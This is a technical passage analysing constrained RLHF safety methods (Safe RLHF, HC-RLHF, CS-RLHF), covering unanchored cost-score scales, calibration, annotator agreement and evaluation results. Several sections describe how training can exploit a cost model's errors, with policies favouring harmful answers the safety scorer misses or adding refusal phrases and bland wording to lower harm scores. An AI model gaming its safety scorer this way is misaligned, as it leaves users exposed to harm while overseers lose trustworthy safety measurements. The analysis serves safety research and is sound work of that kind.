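A policy with an average score of −1 passes if the limit is zero. If we add 4 to the scores for half the prompts, such as those on medical topics, and leave the rest unchanged, the average rises to 1 and the policy fails. Its responses are the same, and the shifted cost model fits the rankings exactly as well as the original.

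The shift changes the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change the best policy at a given multiplier λ. It does change how λ moves during training and whether the policy meets the limit. Training with the shifted scores and a limit of τ is equivalent to training with the original scores and a limit of τ − E[b(x)]. The strictness of a limit of −4, for example, therefore depends on an arbitrary constant.

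HC-RLHF has this problem because it drops the label terms and uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes the label terms as artificially inflating the scores of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. They do widen the gap between the two groups, but they are also the only part of the loss that ties zero to a human judgement, which the paper's description leaves out.

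The paper nevertheless calls τ the allowable tolerance for harm, and tests five values. The developers trained models based on Llama 3.2 3B, using 72,000 samples for training and another 4,000 for the safety test. They ran each method once at each value of τ and checked the resulting average score on a large held-out dataset.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
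| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |
| Equivalent limit if every score were 5 points higher | 5 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −7 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, shows how the same policies, with the same verdicts, would look under a cost model that fits the rankings just as well. The distances between the limits are still meaningful, because differences between scores for the same prompt are tied to how often annotators prefer one response to the other. But the limits' position on the scale has no such meaning, so nobody can tell from the table whether a limit of −12 is demanding or whether a limit of 0 already was.

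The comparison between the two methods is still valid, since both used the same cost model and any shift affected them equally, but it is weak evidence. The developers acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate, and the table gives no averages, so a miss at −9 could mean an average of −8.9 or of −5. HC-RLHF also deliberately trains toward an average below the stated limit. Its pessimistic training constraint adds about half a standard deviation to the average score if batches contain 128 responses, as the published settings suggest. With a standard deviation of 4 points, HC-RLHF would be training toward an average about 2 points below the limit, while Safe RLHF trains toward the limit itself. Safe RLHF might have passed the tests it failed if it had been trained with a lower limit.

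The printed safety test fails to subtract τ, and the proof contains the same mistake. The omission doesn't affect the verdicts in the table, because the developers reached them in a separate evaluation that used the full definition of g.

Other results in the HC-RLHF paper also rely on the unanchored zero. In its plots, scores to the right of a line at zero count as harmful, and in its tables, between 97 and 99 percent of responses count as safe on that basis. A shift in the scores would change all of these counts, but not the comparisons by the GPT-4-class judge, which don't involve the cost model.

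#### Could anything else fix the zero?

One candidate, found in the appendices, is a penalty on the squared size of the scores. HC-RLHF's developers say they used Safe RLHF's hyperparameters except where they state otherwise, and those include the coefficient for this penalty. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in their first round of Safe RLHF and to 0.01 in the other two. The HC-RLHF paper doesn't specify which value it used.

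With a coefficient of 0, the zero point depends on initialization and the course of training. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty sets the zero point, but in an unhelpful place. Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the ranking loss, so the shift depends only on the penalty, and a sum of squares is smallest when the scores average zero. A flexible enough cost model would therefore center the scores of the training responses to each prompt around zero. The slightly worse responses to a request for a cake recipe would then score above zero even if all the responses were harmless, and the milder responses to another prompt would score below zero even if all of them were harmful.

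The limits in the table suggest that the penalty was probably turned off. If a prompt has only one pair of responses and annotators always rank them the same way, a coefficient of 0.01 would make the scores settle at about 2 and −2. Averages of −7 and −12 are hard to reconcile with scores that small, although a trained policy can produce responses with scores far outside the range of the training data.

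A developer in this position could look for the zero afterward. The dataset that HC-RLHF used contains safety labels, so the developer could find the score at which half the responses are labeled harmful and subtract it from every score. This would correct only a shift that is the same for all prompts, and the ranking loss allows the shift to vary in any way from prompt to prompt.

Another option is to measure scores relative to the starting model rather than an absolute zero. Subtracting the average score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt cancels b(x), whatever it is. A limit of −4 would then require responses to score four points lower on average than the starting model's. This requirement is well defined, but a policy can meet it and still be very harmful if the starting model was harmful enough.

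### The size of a point

Safe RLHF's own cost models did use the label terms, so their zero has a meaning. A limit other than zero also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the average. A policy that met a limit of zero still meets it, but a policy with an average of −1.5, which used to miss a limit of −3, now meets it.

A cost model is calibrated if annotators label a fraction σ(C) of the responses with score C as harmful. If every cost model were calibrated, their scores would be on the same scale, and a score of −3 would always mean that annotators label 4.7 percent of such responses as harmful.

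Dai and colleagues trained three successive policies, Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. They trained a new cost model for each round and applied the squared-score penalty in the second and third rounds but not the first. The penalty substantially affects the scale of the scores. Consider a pair of responses that annotators always label and rank the same way, one harmful and one harmless. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so the final scores depend on when training stops, which in this case was after two passes through the data. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the loss is lowest when the harmful response scores about 3.4 and the harmless one about −3.4. The harmless response then has a predicted 3.3 percent chance of being labeled harmful, although it never is.

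On that scale, an average of −3 is close to the best that such a policy could do. Under a cost model trained without the penalty, which might score plainly harmless responses at −10, the same limit would be much looser. The calculation is idealized, since a harmless response that is judged safer than other harmless ones can score lower, and a network doesn't find the best score for every response. But it shows that one can't compare limits across cost models by comparing the numbers.

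Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 were trained with the same limit, −3, and the same penalty, but each round added new responses and new prompts chosen to draw harmful answers from the latest policy. A cost model trained on this data could be less confident than its predecessor, or overconfident on different responses, and either would change how strict a limit of −3 is. To compare the three policies, Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on balanced data from all the rounds. This model scores the policies on a common scale, but each training limit was set on the scale of that round's own cost model.

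### What an average of −3 allows

Suppose the cost model is perfectly calibrated. Dai and colleagues introduce the parameter d, which sets the limit at −d, to "exert control over the probability of generating harmful responses". The control is loose, because an average of log-odds doesn't determine an average probability. The following policies all have an average score of −3.

| Scores of the policy's responses | Share scoring above zero | Predicted share of harmful labels |
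|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 90% at −4.5, 10% at 10.5 | 10% | 11% |
| 60% at −7, 40% at 3 | 40% | 38% |

An estimate of σ(−3), or 4.7 percent harmful responses, would be right for the first policy but too low by a factor of eight for the third. The estimate can also be too high. If 99.9 percent of responses scored −4 and the rest scored very high, the average could still be −3 with fewer than 2 percent of responses harmful.

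Training doesn't correct for this. At a given λ, the penalty is proportional to the score, so lowering a score from −4 to −8 reduces the penalty as much as lowering one from 4 to 0. The first change reduces the chance of a harmful label from 1.8 percent to 0.03 percent, while the second reduces it from 98 percent to 50 percent. If making refusals more emphatic is easier than repairing harmful answers, the optimizer can meet the limit mostly through the refusals.

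The share of responses that can score above zero while the average stays within the limit depends on how low scores can get. Suppose no response scores below −m, and the average is at most −t. If a share q of the responses score above zero, the rest can lower the average by at most m(1 − q) points, so q must be less than 1 − t/m. For an average of −3, up to 12 percent of responses can score above zero if the lowest possible score is −3.4, up to 57 percent if it is −7, and up to 85 percent if it is −20. With a limit of zero, the formula rules out only the case in which every response scores above zero.

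The floor on individual scores matters as much as the limit on their average, but the published runs set only the limit. A developer could raise the floor by clipping low scores before averaging them, so that any score below, say, −4 counts as −4. An average of −3 would then guarantee that fewer than a quarter of the responses score above zero.

### A limit stated in terms of harm

The cost model in CS-RLHF, the variant with a fixed penalty, avoids part of the problem. Pandit and colleagues train it on labels alone and pass its output through σ, so each score lies between 0 and 1. If those scores are calibrated, their average is the expected share of harmful labels. The policies in the last table would have average costs of 0.047, 0.11 and 0.38, so only the first would meet a limit of 0.05. Offsetting is also much weaker, because a response can't score below zero. If the average is at most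 d, at most a share 2d of the responses can score 0.5 or higher.

A probability scale also makes a lax limit easy to recognize. The published CS-RLHF runs used limits of 0.4 and 0.5, if the signs are read as in Safe RLHF. With calibrated scores, these limits would permit policies for which annotators label 40 or 50 percent of responses harmful. Human evaluators found the trained policies considerably safer than that, so the limits did not describe how safe the policies were.

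One could convert Safe RLHF's scores in the same way, by averaging σ(C) instead of C. This would also help the held-out safety test, because the margin from Hoeffding's inequality shrinks to 0.017 for scores between 0 and 1, with 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1. A developer could then test a claim such as "annotators following these guidelines would label at most 5 percent of this policy's responses to these prompts harmful". The policy would pass if its average predicted probability of harm were 3.3 percent or lower.

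The claim would be true only if the probabilities were accurate for the policy under test. Calibration on the cost model's training data isn't enough, because the finished policy writes different responses, and training may have favored those whose harm the cost model underestimates. Someone has to label a sample of the policy's own responses and compare the labels with the predictions, then repeat this after each new cost model. The claim also needs to include the labeling guidelines, since a stricter definition of "harmful" changes which responses are borderline and therefore where the zero point lies.

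Such a limit would count a rude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one harmful label each. A developer who cares about the difference needs labels for severity. The dataset paper *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) takes a step in that direction by training a severity-sensitive moderation model.

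## How well do the scores match human judgement and actual harm?

A low average score is weak evidence of safety unless the cost model predicts annotators' verdicts well and those verdicts track actual harm. Dai and colleagues measured how well their cost models predict the verdicts on test data kept out of training. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response that annotators judged more harmful got the higher score. Classification accuracy is the share of responses whose score fell on the correct side of zero.

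| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified, all rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The data changed between rounds, so the drop from 96 to about 85 percent doesn't show that the later models were worse. From the second round on, researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the latest policy, and the responses came from a policy that training had already made safer. These responses are probably harder to classify, but they are closer to what a cost model has to score late in training, so 85 percent is the more relevant figure.

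### How much annotators agree

Annotators often disagree on the rankings, so a ranking accuracy of 75 percent is better than it looks next to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 66.53 percent of the time on safety and 69.00 percent on helpfulness, compared with 61.65 percent when they gave a single overall preference. That comparison suggests that the safety and helpfulness figures describe rankings of pairs, not the safe or unsafe labels.

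The agreement rate between annotators limits how accurate any cost model could be. If a share p of annotators would call response a more harmful than response b, two annotators picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible model always predicts the majority's choice, so it matches a random annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If the level of disagreement were the same on every pair, agreement of 66.53 percent would imply a 79 percent majority on each, and no model could exceed 79 percent accuracy. If annotators were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum accuracy would be about 67 percent. Other mixtures with the same agreement rate give a maximum between these two.

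The Beaver cost models, at 70 to 76 percent, fall inside that range. They may already rank responses about as well as individual human judgements allow, in which case a larger network would not help much. They have learned to predict the opinions of about 70 people who were recruited by one annotation firm and passed the research team's entry test.

The team's quality checks seem to imply more agreement between annotators than was reported. The researchers inspected at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the sample. If two annotators each gave the researchers' own answer 90 percent of the time, they could disagree with each other on at most 20 percent of items, but the reported disagreement is 33 percent. The 90 percent and 33 percent figures must therefore measure different things. Inspectors who saw an annotator's choice may have accepted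 it when it was defensible, even if they would have chosen differently.

### Accuracy and missed harm

Classification accuracy gives equal weight to a harmful response that passes and a harmless one that fails. The table shows four invented tests, each with 1,000 responses and a cost model accuracy of 86 percent.

| Harmful responses in the test | Errors | Share of harmful responses that pass | Share of passing responses that are harmful |
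|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 140 false alarms | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 70 misses, 70 false alarms | 14% | 14% |
| 500 | 140 misses | 28% | 22% |
| 100 | 100 misses, 40 false alarms | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the cost model misses every harmful response. This becomes possible as a policy gets safer, because harmful responses make up a smaller share of all responses. Dai and colleagues publish only the overall accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the errors were misses.

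A model with a high average score can also be weak on particular kinds of harm. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, splits its safety test into five parts. One reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, averaged 87.1 percent, with 98.1 percent on one set of requests that a chatbot should refuse and 60.3 percent on another, where guessing would give 50 percent. A second model, SOLAR-10.7B, had a similar average of 85.5 percent, but it scored 84.6 percent on the set where RM-Mistral-7B was weak and only 65.0 percent on a set of dangerous requests. Both are general-purpose models, but a Safe RLHF cost model could easily be as uneven across its 14 categories of harm. The Safe RLHF annotators checked each exchange against every category, so a breakdown by category would not need new labels.

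A reward model's accuracy also only loosely predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, treated one reward model as the ground truth and found that training against other reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Accuracy also doesn't test the size of the scores, which is what the constraint averages. In a worked example from PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the model card for the first Beaver cost model, a user says hello and the assistant offers to help. The exchange scores −10.75, but a test of accuracy would also count it as correct if it scored −1. Read as log-odds, −10.75 means a chance of about 1 in 47,000 that an annotator would label the greeting harmful. That may well be right, but checking it would take an enormous number of labels. Under a limit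 of zero, one such greeting offsets three responses that score 3.5, each of which has a 97 percent chance of being labelled harmful.

### What human evaluators found

The best evidence for Safe RLHF comes from human labels rather than the cost model's scores. Dai and colleagues had annotators label responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and from the policy trained in each round. The share labeled harmful fell from 53.08 percent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 percent for Beaver-v3, the final policy.

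In pairwise comparisons, human evaluators rated Beaver-v3 238 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for harmlessness and 364 points above it for helpfulness, so it didn't become less harmful by refusing everything. By the usual Elo formula, they would prefer its responses about 80 percent of the time for harmlessness and 89 percent for helpfulness. GPT-4's ratings also showed large gains on both.

These results are good evidence that the pipeline as a whole works, and that the cost scores carried enough information to steer the policy away from harmful responses. But the pipeline also includes two rounds of searching for prompts that still caused problems, fresh labels, new cost models and human checks on which stage of training to keep, so we can't attribute the results to the constraint alone.

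The 2.45 percent share of harmful responses was measured and doesn't follow from the constraint. Even with a perfectly calibrated cost model, an average score of −3 is compatible with a far larger share. The unified cost model also couldn't have established the 2.45 percent figure by itself, because its error rate of 14 percent is nearly six times as large.

The figure of 2.45 percent harmful responses applies to a particular set of prompts. Dai and colleagues wrote some of them to cover the 14 categories, took others from public datasets and kept them out of training, and added a tenth of the prompts from each round's search for weaknesses. That last group closely resembles the training prompts because the same researchers produced both in the same sessions. The figure also depends on how the policy generated its responses. For the plots of cost scores on this evaluation set, the team used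 greedy search, which always picks the most likely next token, but during training they sampled responses with a good deal of randomness. If the annotators read the greedy responses, 2.45 percent describes the policy's most typical answers, and the share of harmful responses could be higher under random sampling.

Other evaluators, working with Pandit and colleagues, used different prompts and found Safe RLHF much less safe. They judged 43 percent of its JailbreakBench responses unsafe.

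### A competitor's test of the cost model

Pandit and colleagues also compared the Safe RLHF cost model with the one they built for CS-RLHF. They took 1,000 prompts from their own test data, generated a response to each prompt with each policy, and scored all the responses with both cost models. Human reviewers then judged the responses that each cost model had scored as safe.

| Policy that wrote the responses | Cost model | Passed as safe | Passed, but judged unsafe | Unsafe share of those passed |
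|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 | 9.2% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 | 5.7% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 | 6.2% |

A pass from either cost model was about equally reliable, but the older model passed fewer responses. Reviewers judged at least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses safe. The older model passed only 86 of these and rejected the other 628 or more.

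The CS-RLHF model passed about eight times as many safe responses as the Safe RLHF model, 714 to 86, but the paper's introduction describes this as being about eight times more efficient at "identifying unsafe responses". The CS-RLHF model did worse on unsafe responses. It passed 72 of them, which is at least a quarter, since at most 286 of the 1,000 responses can have been unsafe. The Safe RLHF model passed at most 11 percent. Pandit and colleagues had earlier tested their cost model on 48 held-out examples, and it caught all 21 unsafe ones, but the sample was small and came from the same curated collection as the training data.

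#### Which cutoff did they use?

How strict the older model appears depends on the cutoff between safe and unsafe scores. Pandit and colleagues say in an appendix that Safe RLHF treats scores of zero or below as safe, but they don't state the cutoff they used in this test. The scores they print for the older model raise doubts because all of them lie between 0.586 and 0.985, even for plainly harmless exchanges. A suggestion to read or watch people while waiting at an airport scores 0.586. If that is a raw score, it is 11 points above the greeting in PKU-Alignment's example. If Pandit and colleagues first converted the scores to probabilities, 0.586 corresponds to a raw score of 0.35, which is still on the unsafe side of zero.

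This is hard to reconcile with the original results. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation set, the unified cost model scored roughly half of Alpaca-7B's responses above zero and half below, which fits the 53 percent that annotators labeled harmful. Most of the trained policies' responses scored below zero. Harder prompts could explain some of the difference, but not why the cost model rejected so many responses that Pandit and colleagues' reviewers considered safe.

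Pandit and colleagues also tested the older model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, of which annotators had labeled 466 safe and 534 unsafe. The model flagged every unsafe example but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8 percent, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84 and 96 percent on the same kind of data. The scores could be reasonable but the cutoff in the wrong place. Pandit and colleagues could also have used a different checkpoint, or the right one without the conversation template given in the model card. A measure that needs no cutoff, such as how often a random unsafe response outscores a random safe one, would help to distinguish a bad cutoff from bad scores.

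For the same test, Pandit and colleagues retrained their cost model on Safe RLHF's training data, so both models learned from the same annotators. The retrained model classified 97 percent of the examples correctly, with 8 misses and 22 false alarms. This is the fairest evidence for their approach because it doesn't rely on their own labels. It suggests that a plain classifier can predict these safety labels very well. The figures for the Safe RLHF cost model conflict, so it is unclear how much better the retrained model is.

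#### Alarming words in harmless text

Pandit and colleagues argue that the older model reacts to keywords rather than meaning. A wrong cutoff could instead explain some of their examples. Six of the examples have human labels. The one unsafe response scores 0.839 and the five safe ones score between 0.598 and 0.800, so a cutoff of 0.82 would sort all six correctly.

Other errors would remain at any cutoff. When a user asks for a good place to commit a murder, the refusal scores 0.985, while the unsafe response scores 0.839. Advice on how to "crush" the competition at a bake sale scores 0.724, more than the advice about airports. The scores seem to rise with alarming words in the prompt or response, although the developers of a rival model chose these examples.

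Their own cost model has the same problem to a lesser degree. It scores the bake sale advice 0.419 and the airport advice 0.018, on a scale where 1 means unsafe. Both scores are below 0.5, so the model correctly classifies both responses as safe. But the constraint averages the scores themselves, and 0.419 would exceed a limit of 0.4, apparently one of the two used in the published runs. A score of 0.419 would be calibrated only if annotators labeled about four in ten such responses unsafe.

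XSTest is a public set of prompts made to expose this weakness. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 that are harmful. Pandit and colleagues had both policies respond to all 450, then combined the results into one number, weighting the harmless prompts 0.7 and the harmful ones 0.3.

| Judge | Score on Safe RLHF's responses | Score on CS-RLHF's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
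| CS-RLHF cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Human reviewers | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The scores appear to measure leniency rather than accuracy. For the harmful prompts, the formula counts "correct refusals", and the older cost model gets only 14 out of 200 on the Safe RLHF policy's responses. A model that flags nearly everything could get such a low count only if a correct refusal means a response that the judge passes as safe. In that case, a cost model that passed every response would score 1.00 and beat the human reviewers.

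A cost model should be judged by how closely it matches the reviewers, and CS-RLHF's is clearly better at this at the cutoffs used. It errs on the lenient side. It passed 434 of the responses from its own policy, while the reviewers passed 416, so it passed at least 18 that they rejected. The two may also have disagreed on other responses, but the totals don't show how many, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

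Pandit and colleagues repeated their four-way comparison of cost models and training objectives on the 200 JailbreakBench prompts. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an external safety classifier, judged the responses. From the original Safe RLHF to the full CS-RLHF, the evaluators judged 57.0, 67.5, 71.0 and 91.5 percent of the responses safe, and WildGuard judged 53.0, 63.5, 68.0 and 93.5 percent safe. Both put the policies in the same order, which supports the claim that CS-RLHF's policy is safer on these prompts. But WildGuard judged fewer responses safe than the evaluators did for the three less safe policies, and more for the safest. That last difference is two percentage points, or four responses, so the reversal may be chance. If it were real, a developer who corrected WildGuard's figures using human labels from one policy could make them less accurate for another.

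### What the labels leave out

A cost model that predicted every label perfectly would still reproduce any errors in the labels. Annotators see only the prompt and the response, but the harm also depends on who reads the response and what they could have done without it.

The true cost C* of a response to a prompt is the average harm it adds across everyone who asks, compared with what they would have done otherwise. An annotator knows neither the mix of readers nor their alternatives, and has to guess both from the wording. In an invented case, 10,000 people ask a chatbot how a lock pick works and all get the same clear explanation. Twenty of them are planning a burglary, but nineteen of those would have found a video on the subject within minutes, so the explanation adds at most one burglary. If the chatbot served only trainee locksmiths, the same explanation would add none.

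Labeling guidelines replace such guesses with fixed rules. Pandit and colleagues label any content with possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user seems to intend, and leave modeling intent to future work. One of their prompts asks how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance. The response suggests secret codes, the Tor browser and messages in a bottle. They label the exchange unsafe, and their cost model also rates it unsafe, with a score of 0.994, although few readers would learn anything new. The exchange doesn't clearly fall under any of Safe RLHF's 14 categories, so annotators following Safe RLHF's guidelines might well have labeled it safe, even though the text would do the same harm under either label.

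Labels also reflect what a response appears to do, because annotators can't test it. Pandit and colleagues mark a garbled bomb recipe that calls for food coloring as unsafe, but they mark as safe a response claiming that nobody can launder money through a business because it is illegal. That claim is false, and Safe RLHF's categories include misinformation about laws. This mistake is easy to spot and does no damage, but a wrong drug dose is harder to spot and more dangerous.

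None of the accuracy figures would reveal an error of this kind. Disagreement between annotators shows where their judgements are noisy, but if they all make the same mistake, they agree perfectly. The cost model then learns to give low scores to the responses they misjudged, and those scores match the held-out labels, which contain the same mistake.

Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so it can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Pandit and colleagues tried five conversations that moved step by step toward a harmful request. One began with historical murders that had gone undetected, went on to how the killers hid the evidence, and ended by asking for a modern plan. Human annotators judged whether each policy eventually gave harmful instructions. Safe RLHF failed in three conversations and CS-RLHF in two, but five conversations are too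 few to rank them. A single-exchange label might have caught these failures, because an annotator could recognize the answer as harmful, but it would not catch harm that a user pieces together from answers that would each be correctly labelled safe.

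## Does training exploit the cost model's errors?

A cost model that makes few mistakes on a random sample of responses can make many on a trained policy's responses, because training changes which responses the policy gives. At a given multiplier λ, Safe RLHF makes responses with a high R − λC more likely, where R is the reward and C is the cost score. The table gives invented scores for three responses to a dangerous request.

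| Response | Reward R | Cost score C | R − λC at λ = 1 | R − λC at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful answer, recognized by the cost model | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Harmful answer, missed by the cost model | 2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |

Training favors the missed answer at both values of λ. It earns the reward for a useful answer, and its low cost score helps the policy meet the limit. The algorithm samples responses and reinforces those with a high reward and a low cost score, whatever the reason for the low score, so the policy can exploit the cost model's error without detecting it.

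### A selection example

Suppose the starting model can give 1,000 equally likely responses to a set of prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. A cost model that correctly classifies 86 percent of each group passes 14 harmful responses and 774 harmless ones. If the policy learned only to avoid responses that score above zero, 14 of the remaining 788 would be harmful, or 1.8 percent, down from 10 percent.

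Now suppose the missed responses are also more helpful than the harmless ones that pass, and the reward makes each of them 20 times likelier by comparison. The harmful share becomes

(14 × 20) / (14 × 20 + 774) = 27 percent.

If both groups have the same average cost score, the policy's average score doesn't rise, so λ doesn't react. The cost model's accuracy on the original 1,000 responses is also unchanged.

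The penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak enough to allow a 20-fold change in the relative likelihood of two responses. Dai and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.1 and split it evenly between the reward and cost parts of the objective. Relative to R − λC, this is a penalty of strength β(1 + λ)/2, or 0.1 when λ = 1. For two responses with the same cost score, the ideal policy then multiplies their relative likelihood by e^(ΔR/0.1), where ΔR is the difference in reward. A difference of 0.3 gives a factor of 20. In the Bradley–Terry model, that difference corresponds to annotators preferring the first response for helpfulness only 57 percent of the time. The penalty permits this change, but a real training run may stop far short of the ideal policy.

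The example also depends on the missed responses being more helpful. If the cost model misses a garbled bomb recipe, the recipe still gets little extra reward, so training does little to reinforce it. Errors on competent answers are more worrying. If a cost model reacts to alarming words, as Pandit and colleagues argue Safe RLHF's does, a policy could lower its harm score by describing something dangerous in bland language. False alarms steer the policy away from harmless answers that contain alarming words, which makes it less helpful but not more harmful.

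One of Dai and colleagues' examples looks a bit like exploitation of the cost model's errors. When a researcher asked Beaver-v1, the first-round policy, about the ideal murder weapon, it refused at the start and end of its response but discussed weapons in between. Dai and colleagues call this "partial harmfulness" and regard it as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless. But a policy might also produce this text if it had learned that refusal phrases lower the cost score. Without the response's cost score, we can't tell whether the cost model wrongly scored it as safe, or scored it as harmful and training still allowed it because the constraint limits only the average cost.

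### Comparison with ordinary overoptimization

Researchers have mostly studied this problem for rewards. They call it overoptimization when a learned score keeps improving after the quantity it stands for has stopped improving or started to get worse. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels are too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. On the rest, they trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the policy's scores from both models.

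The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to a response. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

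d(α − β′d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β′ log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β′ are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Best-of-n sampling means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. By these formulas, the gold score peaks and then returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

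Larger proxies and more data reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones but overoptimized by about the same amount, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

If a proxy's errors are independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed, choosing responses with higher proxy scores always raises true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. If the errors had half the variance of true quality, two thirds of the apparent gain would be real. Since the gold score fell, the errors must have had some other structure. Independence is particularly doubtful in Safe RLHF because a detailed answer to a dangerous request is likely to be both more helpful and more harmful. When the cost model misses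 such answers, selecting for reward also selects for the cost model's errors.

Safe RLHF tries to raise the reward throughout training, but once the average cost score is below the limit, λ falls, which reduces the pressure to lower the score further. Constant pressure would eventually lead the policy to odd responses with extremely low cost scores and no other merit, and reducing it makes this less likely. Dai and colleagues make a related point when they say that their method avoids over-optimizing harmlessness.

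Training still favors higher reward, though. As λ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first table, the missed answer's lead over the refusal grows from 2 points to 3, because the refusal's very low cost score counts for less. When the average cost score is at the limit, the policy can also increase its reward by replacing harmful answers that the cost model recognizes with ones that it misses. Each replacement lowers the average, which leaves room for higher-reward answers with higher cost scores. Dai and colleagues report that in the third round, responses moved toward higher reward while most of their cost scores stayed on the safe side of zero. A plot of the two scores would look like this whether the cost model was right or the policy was exploiting its errors.

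#### Constraints as a defence

Constraints can also protect against overoptimization if they stop a score from rising beyond the range where it is informative. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. The two rewards were METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference reply, and a score for whether the reply had the same intent as the reference. An average of other text metrics served as a stand-in for true quality. As either reward rose, this average first improved and then got worse. The paper calls the reward value where the decline began the proxy point and uses it as a threshold in constrained training.

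Two of the constrained methods did better than standard PPO, averaged over five runs. One required each reward to reach at least its proxy point, and the other required it to stay exactly there. The second did slightly better, possibly because the first let the intent reward drift past its proxy point after meeting the constraint. Setting the thresholds 10 percent above or below the proxy points gave worse results. Estimating each reward's proxy point separately also gave worse results, because the two rewards were correlated and the best stopping point for one depended on the other.

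Safe RLHF has the same form as the first method. It reduces the pressure on cost once the limit is met, but the cost score can still drift lower as training raises the reward. Using the second method's exact target for harm would be odd, because it would penalize a policy for scoring too safe. Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds where the scores stopped tracking the evaluation metric, whereas Dai and colleagues used limits of 0 and −3 to specify how low the average cost score should be. The correlation result suggests that a cost model's reliable range depends on the reward model used with it, so a developer who changes the reward model should check the cost model again.

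Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding a proxy point requires some access to the ground truth. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied their method to a reward model based on a language model and still needed a gold model to find that point. It repeated the search several times and kept the most cautious value.

### How large can the average error become?

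Even if training perfectly enforces the limit on the average score, the trained policy's average true harm can exceed that limit, because it equals the average score plus the cost model's average error on the policy's responses. One can bound that error using the cost model's error on its training data and a measure of how far the policy has moved from that data.

Let μ be the distribution of the training data, and let ε² be the cost model's mean-square error on it, so that ε² = E_μ[(C* − C)²]. For each response, let w = π/μ be the factor by which the policy makes it more likely than it was in the data. Then

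E_π[C* − C] = E_μ[w·(C* − C)] ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[(C* − C)²] = ε√(1 + χ²),

where χ² = E_μ[w²] − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the policy hasn't moved, w = 1 everywhere, χ² is zero, and the average error is at most ε. Only underestimates of harm can make the left side positive, so one may count overestimates as zero when calculating ε.

In the selection example, suppose the cost model underestimates only the 14 missed responses, each by 8 points. Then ε² = 0.014 × 64 = 0.90, and ε is about 0.95. The table gives the average error for different strengths of selection, ignoring overestimates.

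| How many times likelier reward makes each missed response | Harmful share of the policy's responses | χ² | Average error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 27% | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 64% | 28.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A limit of −3 leaves a margin of 3 points between the average score and zero. This margin covers the average error in the first three rows but not the last; the average error passes 3 when selection is by a factor of about 33. But many responses can be harmful even when the average true cost is below zero. With selection by a factor of 20, the margin covers the average error, but 27 percent of the responses are still harmful.

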